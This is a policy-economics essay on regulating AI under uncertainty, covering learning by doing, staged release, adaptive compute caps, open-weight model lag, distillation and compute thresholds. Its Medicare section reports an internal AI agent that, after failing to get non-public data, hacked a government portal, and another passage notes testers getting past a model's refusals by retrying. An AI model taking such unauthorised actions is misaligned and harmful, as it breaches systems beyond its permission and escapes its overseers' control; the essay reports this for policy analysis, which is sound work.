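Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it also does damage of 4 in each period if AI is harmful, and that a benefit in the second period is worth 0.9 of the same benefit today. Someone who ignored the future would adopt AI only if the probability of harm was below 0.25. Now suppose society can reverse its adoption. Full adoption brings 1 − 4μ on average in the first period. If no harm appears, society carries on and gains another 0.9 in today's terms, and if harm does appear, it stops. The total is

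1 − 4μ + 0.9(1 − μ) = 1.9 − 4.9μ,

which is positive up to a probability of about 0.39. Between 0.25 and 0.39, society should expect to lose from AI in the first period and adopt it fully anyway, because of what it will learn. In general the limit is (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), where b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the discount factor. The 2024 manuscript prints d − δb in the denominator, which would give 0.61, but the payoffs in its own proof give d + δb.

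If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is best only when μ, the probability that AI is harmful, is at most about 0.15. The last unit of adoption brings an expected 1 − 4μ in the first period. If AI is harmful, this unit also locks in a net loss of 3 in the second period, worth 2.7 today. If AI is safe, adopting the unit early brings no extra gain in the second period, because society could have added it then. The last unit is therefore worthwhile only if 1 − 6.7μ is positive.

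| Probability of harm | Best first-period adoption without learning | With learning by doing, reversible | With learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 0.27 | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Irreversibility makes an optimist more careful, as the row for 0.20 shows, but a pessimist should sometimes still experiment. Up to a probability of about 0.29, society should adopt a technology on a limited scale even if it looks harmful on average and cannot be withdrawn. The manuscript's formula puts this limit at 0.33, which is again inconsistent with its payoffs.

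Gans compares learning by doing with lab learning, where researchers can detect harm without anyone adopting AI. With lab learning, there is no need to adopt AI early to gain information, and if adoption is irreversible, an optimist should often delay. With irreversible adoption and a 0.20 probability of harm, waiting for a completely reliable lab test gives an expected total of 0.72, compared with about 0.43 for learning by doing.

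Gans doubts that labs can do this for every harm. They work well for drugs and building materials, which behave in much the same way outside the lab, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. An AI tutor might make students lazy at first and help them later, or a social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and do damage over years. In a later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) called for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while it is still possible to limit them.

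The case for speed also weakens as the possible damage grows. If the damage were 100 instead of 4, someone who ignored the future would adopt AI up to a 1% probability of harm, and someone who counted on learning would adopt it up to about 1.9%. With this discount factor, the prospect of learning can multiply the acceptable probability by at most 1.9. Learning also helps only if society can still stop after the first period, which an extreme catastrophe would prevent.

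### Testing on a few people first

A developer can try a model on a small group before releasing it to everyone. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies when governments should require this. In their model, a test with more users is more likely to reveal something, but the first users add the most. For example, a test with 1% of the users needed to be sure of a result might have a 10% chance of producing one, and a test with 25% might have a 50% chance.

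Developers have some reason to run such tests unprompted, because they suffer part of any harm themselves. When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented the idea, many people found it implausible that companies would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. The researchers now point to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations in April 2026. But because developers bear only part of the harm and tend to be more optimistic than everyone else, in the researchers' model they skip the test too often and expose too many people when they do run one.

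Guerreiro and colleagues show why a tax, economists' usual recommendation for this kind of problem, may fail here. If the government makes developers pay for harm after it happens, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases the model anyway. If the government charges in advance, it has to adjust the tax for each developer's optimism, and developers can lower their bills by pretending to be more worried than they are.

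They propose a two-stage rule. If the risk looks low, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it limits the first release to a set number of users, looks at the results, and then either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In their model this gives the best outcome for society, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. They accept that making developers pay for harm may work well where developers know much more than regulators and the two broadly agree about the risks. It works less well where a developer could not afford to pay for the damage.

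They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator then either allows or forbids release, and testing has no value. This seems too strict for AI, because a developer can run a trial on its own servers before it publishes the model's weights. The two-stage rule still makes sense as long as the irreversible step comes second.

### A speed limit

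*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) is the first paper to put both kinds of learning into one model. The two MIT economists' earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), allowed only for learning by doing. In the new model, what people know depends on both how far the technology has advanced and how much time has passed. Advancing the technology is risky because nobody can undo the advance, but waiting delays the benefits. The two kinds of learning can also interact. For instance, a side effect might appear only in an advanced version of the technology, and only after several years.

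They recommend an adaptive cap, meaning that at each date the regulator sets a maximum level for the technology based on what it knows by then. For example, a regulator might cap training compute at 10^27 operations this year, and next year it could raise the cap to 10^28 if tests and incident reports were reassuring, or leave it unchanged if they weren't. Below the cap, the developer can do as it likes and pays no tax. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would advance the technology if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now.

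Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case than this adaptive cap. The regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned or how far the developer's interests differ from society's, so they judge each policy by how society would fare with the developer for whom that policy works worst.

The proof starts with a developer that knows no more than the regulator. In that case, no policy can do better than the path the regulator would choose for itself. If the developer knows more, it may stay below the cap, and its extra knowledge can only help. It gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from harm, so any news bad enough to make it slow down would make society want to slow down too.

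If the technology has a limited number of possible levels, the cap is the only one of the policies with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace with a clearly better policy. This matters because legislators can rarely bind their successors.

The worst-case guarantee does not mean that the cap gives the best result on average, or against the developer a regulator actually faces. It also rests on several assumptions:

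- **The technology is either good or bad.** If it is good, more of it is always better, and if it is bad, more is always worse. A technology that is safe up to some level and dangerous beyond it doesn't fit.
- **The developer knows at least as much as the regulator.** It is also more willing than society to take risks.
- **There is a single developer, and the cap holds.** The model has no rivals who could ignore the cap.
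- **The developer cannot hide anything the regulator would otherwise learn.** What the regulator knows depends only on the date and the level of the technology.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. They note that slower progress gives society time to prepare, for example to develop vaccines or do safety research. In an extension of the model, a bad technology can become a good one over time, and an adaptive cap is still optimal.

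### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 are a useful test of these assumptions. On 16 September the company disclosed six incidents of worrying behaviour by its models and announced a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). A month later it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI rated two incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

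The best-documented case is a breach of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files.

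OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed a government inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email and about three months after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

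The breach partly supports Acemoglu and Lensman, because OpenAI discovered it without releasing the agent to the public. But waiting alone was not enough, since the evidence was in OpenAI's records for up to eight weeks before the security team found it. Gans assumes that people are more likely to notice a harm the more they use AI, yet here billions of runs were not enough until somebody checked them. How much a company learns may depend more on how hard it looks than on how long it waits or how many customers it has.

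The incident also shows that an AI agent can affect the world outside the lab even when it has no public users. Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of users, which would not have prevented this breach. A limit on what developers may build or run internally could have prevented it, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap can apply to development as well as deployment.

Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that everyone sees the test results before the regulator decides what to do next. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the Australian government. Under a 72-hour deadline like the one in New York's law, counted from 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August. But no reporting deadline would have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach. To shorten that period, a government would have to require companies to monitor their agents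 while they run.

Koh and Sanguanmoo are right that the developer usually knows more than the regulator. Their guarantee still holds if the regulator learns late, but it is less useful because the regulator sets each cap using old information. Their assumption that a developer cannot hide bad news is harder to defend. If the cap rises only after reassuring evidence, a developer has a reason to report slowly or search its records less thoroughly. An adaptive cap therefore needs inspections or penalties for late reporting, which their model does not include.

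This incident partly supports Gans, because it taught a lesson while doing little harm. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or deleted anything. Australia responded with a taskforce and a rapid review, and its government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. Learning by doing is supposed to work like this, with a small harm prompting a response before a larger one occurs. That is less reassuring for dangers whose first clear sign would be a catastrophe.

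### Are quiet years evidence of safety?

In 2023 many prominent people signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the letter looks premature in hindsight. They write that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught us a great deal. Their paper is dated 2 June 2026, and OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal 17 days later. The breach was too minor to prove them wrong, but anyone in Canberra counting incidents would not have known about it for the next 12 weeks.

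A year without known incidents is evidence that AI is safe only to the extent that dangerous AI would have caused one. Let s be the chance that, if AI is dangerous, the harm would have happened and come to light within the year. Gans's formula for updating the probability of harm applies with s in place of x. If that probability starts at 20%, a year without known incidents lowers it to about 2% when s is 0.9, but only to about 18% when s is 0.1.

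AI systems also keep changing, so a year without a disaster is mainly evidence about the systems people used that year. The next year's systems may be able to do new things. Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo (in their main model) instead treat the danger as one fixed fact that people gradually uncover.

Adding one term to Acemoglu and Lensman's equation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each year there is a chance ν (nu) that a technology which has been safe so far becomes dangerous because of new capabilities. The equation is then

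dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ) + ν(1 − μ).

With their values and a ν of 1% a year, the probability of a disaster stays at 20% however many years pass without one, because each such year lowers the probability by exactly as much as the new risk raises it. If ν is 0.5%, the probability drifts down towards 10% but never falls below it. If ν is more than 1%, the probability rises even though nothing has gone wrong. The argument for speeding up gradual adoption over time relies on growing confidence, so it may never apply in this case.

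Experience with older models is still useful, because new models often resemble them and companies reuse safeguards that worked. It is less useful when a new model has a skill its predecessors lacked, such as breaking into protected systems. In that case, tests on the new model itself are better evidence than its predecessors' record.

Governments can also make quiet years more informative by requiring prompt incident reports and checking companies' records. In the earlier example with a fixed danger, one quiet year with an s of 0.9 is as informative as about 22 quiet years with an s of 0.1.

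## Which effects of spreading AI cannot be undone?

Discovering that a technology is dangerous helps only if people can still act on what they learn. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off the day it learns of a danger. It is harder to undo the spread of the model's weights and the methods behind it, the routines that schools and businesses have built around it, and the harm it has already caused.

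### Downloadable weights

Meta could not get LLaMA back from private computers, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back either. Anyone with a surviving copy can upload it again, so no amount of money would undo the spread.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous skills. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer of an open-weight model can never improve the released model's safeguards when someone finds a way round them, and users can remove the refusals trained into it. In AISI's tests, safeguards made little difference. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

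A developer that hosts its model can change or retire it even when customers rely on it. Providers can't do this with open-weight models, which AISI counts as a benefit, so the permanence that worries regulators is also part of what users value.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight release does less lasting damage if a similar open-weight model was about to appear anyway, because the release then only brings the danger forward. How soon one would appear depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

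In the latest measurement, dated 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) counted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* the days that open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. These figures describe single models, so one new release can quickly change the gap.

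Epoch AI, a research group, averaged the lag over a longer period and estimated the error. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that model. The average lag was four months.

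To allow for noise, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. They treated an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test favors open-weight models, and noisier data would make the lag look even shorter. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

The average gap in ability was 8 points on the index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch also warns that its method may understate the gap, because leading companies don't always release their best models and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, which uses 17 benchmarks, likewise finds that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months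 behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, which developers can tune their models to pass.

A general lag is a poor guide to any particular danger, so AISI measured hacking skills separately. It gave models 70 short tasks, five times each. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the simulation as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

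By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of task that models can complete and finds a lag of about 4.4 months.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Earlier proprietary scores | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Ergo) |
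| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |

These estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's results can be compared over time, and the lag it measured for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. A government that plans to regulate after a danger appears in a closed model should probably assume it has about half a year, and possibly only three months, before anyone can download a similar model.

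### The release ladder

Developers can keep more options open by releasing a model in steps. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that repeatedly decides whether to change its AI product or leave it alone. The product's technical state and reputation drift at random, and only the company sees them directly. The company can make a patch, such as a small retraining or a price cut, which is easy to reverse, or a pivot, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse.

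The company patches when z falls to a lower trigger, β₁, and pivots when z rises to an upper trigger, β₂. At each trigger it gains exactly as much from acting as from waiting:

V(β₁) = V(z₁\*) − K₁

V(β₂) = V(z₂\*) − K₂.

Here V is the company's value at a given z. A patch resets the product to z₁\*, and a pivot resets it to z₂\*. The company should wait while z is between the triggers. In the simplest versions of the model, higher costs push the triggers further apart, so the company waits longer and then makes a bigger change.

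Customers have a reason to wait too. Suppose a customer who adopts a product of quality m gains m − p, where p is the price. The product's reputation is improving towards a level M, closing a fraction κ (kappa) of the remaining gap each year, and the discount rate is r. The customer should adopt when the reputation reaches

α = (κM + rp) / (κ + r).

With M at 10, p at 4, κ at 20% and r at 5%, the threshold for adoption, α, is 8.8, even though adoption would be worthwhile from 4. If improvement is slower, with κ at 5%, α drops to 7. Faster improvement is therefore a reason to adopt later, as Tewari also found.

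The company in this model also controls how often it publishes test results, and it stops publishing them just before a patch or pivot so that a chance bad result doesn't unsettle its customers. Buhai would allow such pauses if companies announce them in advance and keep them short. The pauses would leave a regulator that relies on developers' disclosures with the least information just before the largest changes.

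Buhai counts only the benefits to the company and its customers. Neither step harms anyone else or is permanent, since the company can always pivot again. Publishing weights is therefore not a step on this ladder. If a step could also hurt third parties, society should add the expected harm to the step's cost, which would widen the range in which waiting is best. A company that ignores this harm will act too early. Buhai also describes how to test the model against companies' release records, but leaves the tests to later work.

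### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

For a model with dangerous skills, it is more useful to distinguish three stages of release: access for a few partners, a hosted service for everyone, and published weights. The developer can reverse the first two but not the third.

Anthropic took the first two steps in 2026. On 7 April it published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic decided not to release it broadly. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes the restricted programme, Project Glasswing, as a way to let defenders get ahead before less responsible actors had equivalent models. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company explains that its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model.

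Anthropic could have reversed either step by dropping a partner, diverting more requests or closing the service. During the nine weeks, the public went without some useful work from the model, and defenders had time to fix software. Because Anthropic kept the weights, this protection continued after June. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on hacking, one that matches Mythos Preview would be due in October or November. It could take longer. AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the unusually large jump that closed models made in April.

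One company's restraint also limits access only to its own model. AISI attributes that jump to both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Epoch's data show that GPT-5.5 was available to customers from 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI hosts GPT-5.5, so it too could still withdraw its model.

Staged release also makes the lag harder to measure. Mozilla notes that one leading index scores Fable 5 together with its fallback model. Comparisons on that index may therefore understate how far ahead the underlying model is.

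### Published methods and copied answers

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and no one could withdraw that knowledge now. Leaked methods are only a little easier to contain. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. A court can punish a thief and order a company to stop using what it received, but it can't make engineers forget what they learned. A method spreads more slowly than a file of weights because whoever learns it still needs chips, data and skilled staff. However, the computing required keeps falling.

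Hosting a model protects its weights but not everything the model has learned. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains another model to produce similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of breaking such rules. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, hiding behind resellers and proxy services and switching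 routes when a developer blocked them. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' AI strategy and believe that it greatly shortens development and lowers its cost.

Few people dispute that distillation happens, but there is disagreement about how much of China's progress it explains. Just Security, a law and policy site, concludes that engineering alone did not produce China's efficiency gains. It cites Anthropic's finding that three of the companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, according to TechRadar. In the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a US official says that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers say it was one factor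 among several.

Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of its speculative estimate for GPT-5, yet the two models' scores are less than 2 points apart. Distillation, better algorithms, and the nearly six months of public research between the two releases could each explain some of the difference in training compute. The number of copied exchanges isn't enough to determine how much is due to each.

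A better test would come when American developers block distillation more effectively. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, Axios reports. If he is right, the lag should grow. Raschka's figure of 93 days for a Moonshot model doesn't show such growth yet, but Moonshot may have collected its data before any new barriers went up.

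Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, makes hosted access harder to reverse. A developer can close an account within minutes, but it can't retrieve the answers or remove a skill from a model that someone has already trained on them. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI also publish their models' weights, so a skill they copied from a hosted model can end up in files that nobody can recall.

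### Schools and businesses that depend on AI

An organisation can stop using an AI system at any time, but it may no longer be able to work as it did before. *The Prophylactic Move*, from the legal newsletter Decoded by Counsel, calls such a deployment a "one-way gate". When a supplier withdraws the technology, its customers have to untangle data arrangements, redesign workflows and replace knowledge that existed only in the system. The developer's power to withdraw a hosted model is therefore a risk to them. Returning to the old methods is possible but may mean rehiring and retraining people, and it costs more as staff who remember those methods leave.

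Schools are the best-known example, because Acemoglu and Lensman suggested that they might be unable to get rid of language models even if students were learning less. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts moved toward getting rid of them. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

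These decisions count against the strongest version of the claim. Almost four years after ChatGPT appeared, two very large school systems still had the authority and the political support to say no. A district can also act without the developer's help, by blocking websites and changing what it accepts as students' own work. The direct drawbacks are modest: teachers have to revise lessons, and some students lose a tutor or translator.

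But bringing back the rules of 2022 doesn't bring back the conditions. Students can still use a chatbot on their phones at home, so teachers can't go back to trusting homework. A student who missed a year of writing practice has to make it up, and the school has to find time for it. New York's ban also doesn't cover high schools, which are closer to the secondary schools in Acemoglu and Lensman's example.

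The bans also may not last. New York blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and lifted the block that May. A stronger test would be a district that finds clear harm and tries to keep a ban for several years. If it gives up because students and teachers can no longer manage without AI, Acemoglu and Lensman will have been right. The bans show only that adoption in schools was still partly reversible in 2026.

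### Harm already done

Nobody can make stolen medical records private again or bring back a patient who died because a cyberattack closed a hospital. These losses are permanent whether the attacker used a hosted model or a downloaded one. Some other losses can be repaired, since money can make up for a stolen deposit and a company can rebuild its computers from backups.

After an attack, a developer that hosts its model can help prevent the next one by searching its logs, blocking the attacker and adding a safeguard for all users at once. If the attacker has downloaded the model's weights, they can carry on, and others can copy the method. How much hosting helps depends on how quickly the developer notices the attack. In the Medicare case, OpenAI controlled the agent completely and still took up to eight weeks to record the breach.

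### When a released model matters less

The benefits of releasing AI models openly can last as long as the risks. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models for a language with no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. AISI notes that organisations can run open-weight models without sending data to the provider, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. A ban on open weights would prevent some of this work. Mozilla reports that Washington debated such a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

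Released models also become outdated, but commercial value is a poor guide to danger. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because these models can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. An old model loses customers when a better one appears, but it is still as good at hacking as it was when it was released, and it becomes less dangerous only when its targets become harder to attack.

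People disagree about whether openness speeds that up. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

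A simple calculation shows why the speed of defence matters so much. Suppose that the monthly harm a public model could do falls by half every H months as defenders fix weaknesses, and that they work equally fast whether or not the model is public. Holding back the weights for L months then avoids this share of the total harm:

1 − 2^(−L/H).

If defenders halve the harm every three months, as they might with software flaws, a four-month delay avoids 60% of it and a seven-month delay avoids 80%. If they need three years to halve it, as they might with knowledge of how to make a pathogen, the same delays avoid only 7% and 13%.

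A lag of a few months can therefore be enough for a programme like Glasswing if defenders use the time. If Delangue is right that defenders need open models to work quickly, withholding weights would lengthen H and lose part of the gain. A few months of delay achieve very little against a danger that fades over decades, so a government would have to keep the capability out of downloadable models altogether.

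## How fast do better algorithms weaken control through computing power?

To keep a dangerous capability out of downloadable models, a government has to know who could train such a model. It can't monitor every programmer, so compute governance regulates AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. Training is therefore the easiest stage to control, but only as long as it needs that many chips.

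### Thresholds based on computing power

Almost all high-end AI chips come from a few factories, which depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They could check the location of future chips using timed signals between the chips and servers around the world, although anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its response. Most of the paper's other methods need years of research.

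Current laws rely on a simpler tool, a threshold of training compute. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and California's and New York's is 10^26. Developers may train models above these thresholds but take on extra duties if they do.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and the biggest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. More and more models will therefore exceed any given threshold, including many that are no longer remarkable. Better algorithms also let developers reach dangerous capabilities while staying below the threshold. Lawmakers can fix the first problem by raising the threshold, but that makes the second one worse.

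### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Researchers often combine it with the compute actually used:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

If a new method reaches the same test score with a tenth of the computation, a developer who uses 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 10^26, measured against the old method. The developer can match the old model's score with less computation or build a better model with the same amount.

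The best-known estimate of how fast efficiency improves comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year. They looked only at pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The period they studied ended before developers began training models to reason at length.

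A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI. The study used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, it fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median estimate was a 16-fold fall per year. An average that gave more weight to better-documented scores was about 60-fold.

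*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls. Its estimates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. One reader took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute had driven the result. Without those two models, the average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the more reliable figure. The reader and the author still made similar predictions for one particular score. The author predicted that the compute needed to reach it would fall 20-fold within a year, and the reader, taking the same data at face value, predicted about 13-fold.

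In February 2026, Epoch AI published a reassessment by Ho, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He now thinks the rate of algorithmic progress is around 10 times a year, including post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and says his best guess might change from one day to the next.

Ho also doubts that better algorithms alone could produce gains of 10 times a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a million-fold gain, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. He attributes much of the gain to better training data, including text written by stronger models, and some of it to methods that work best at large scale.

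Other figures are lower. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed a factor of about 4 a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5. The most important of the four is that the computation needed to run a model fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The other three were based on training and pulled the average down.

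| Source | Data and method | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Models from 2012–2023, statistical model | Pre-training | 3 times |
| MIRI, December 2025 | Models from 2023–2025, lines through the cheapest models at each score | Catching up with known capabilities | 16 times (median) or 60 times (weighted average) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Review of earlier estimates, with a personal best guess | All stages of training | 10 times |
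| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Four pooled estimates | Mainly running models | 2.5 times |

### Why the estimates differ

Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the goal is achievable, can often copy published methods, and can train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Analysts then count only the compute used to train the follower's model and leave out the compute used to train the stronger one. In an early example of distillation, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the compute.

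Progress at the frontier is harder to observe. Measuring it requires knowing how well an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it at the time, so researchers rely on assumptions. Ho assumed in one paper that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, an assumption he now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of progress could be as low as one-ninth of that paper's estimate.

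A government that wants to contain a known danger should focus mainly on the catch-up rate, which determines how soon other developers can reproduce the danger. The frontier rate is more useful for predicting when the next danger will appear.

### How long does a threshold last?

If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, it takes ln F / ln g years to fall by a factor of F.

| Yearly fall | Time for a 10-fold fall | Time for a 1,000-fold fall |
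|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 3 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

Once better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for training 1,000-fold, ten chips could train the equivalent of a model that takes ten thousand chips today, in the same amount of time. A national agency can keep track of buildings with ten thousand chips, but it is very unlikely to find everyone who owns ten.

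The legal thresholds fail long before that. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations, a 10-fold fall in the compute needed would let later developers reach it without exceeding California's threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 with perhaps a tenth of the compute, already falls below the EU's threshold. A fall of that size in under six months would be faster than even the 60-times rate, though one pair of models proves little. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it must first notice and assess the model.

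All these times assume a constant rate. MIRI's data cover only two and a half years, so a rate of 60 may not last. The rate could also rise, since nearly all the data predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026. In Tadepalli's simulation, AI kept speeding up its own development with a fixed stock of chips in 49% of runs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

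Even a small loss of control can make acting now better than waiting. In the version of Pindyck's example where a later rule works less well, a loss of about 7% was enough.

### The argument of *The Closing Window*

Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks whether governments could still halt AI if they later decided they had to. He does not call for a halt today.

He first considers what happens after someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Deleting it would not reassure a rival state, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Governments would then have to monitor every cluster that could run the model, including very small ones, which would be far harder than preventing the training.

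To prevent it, states would ban training above a compute threshold and move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips and let other states check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models that were not themselves dangerous.

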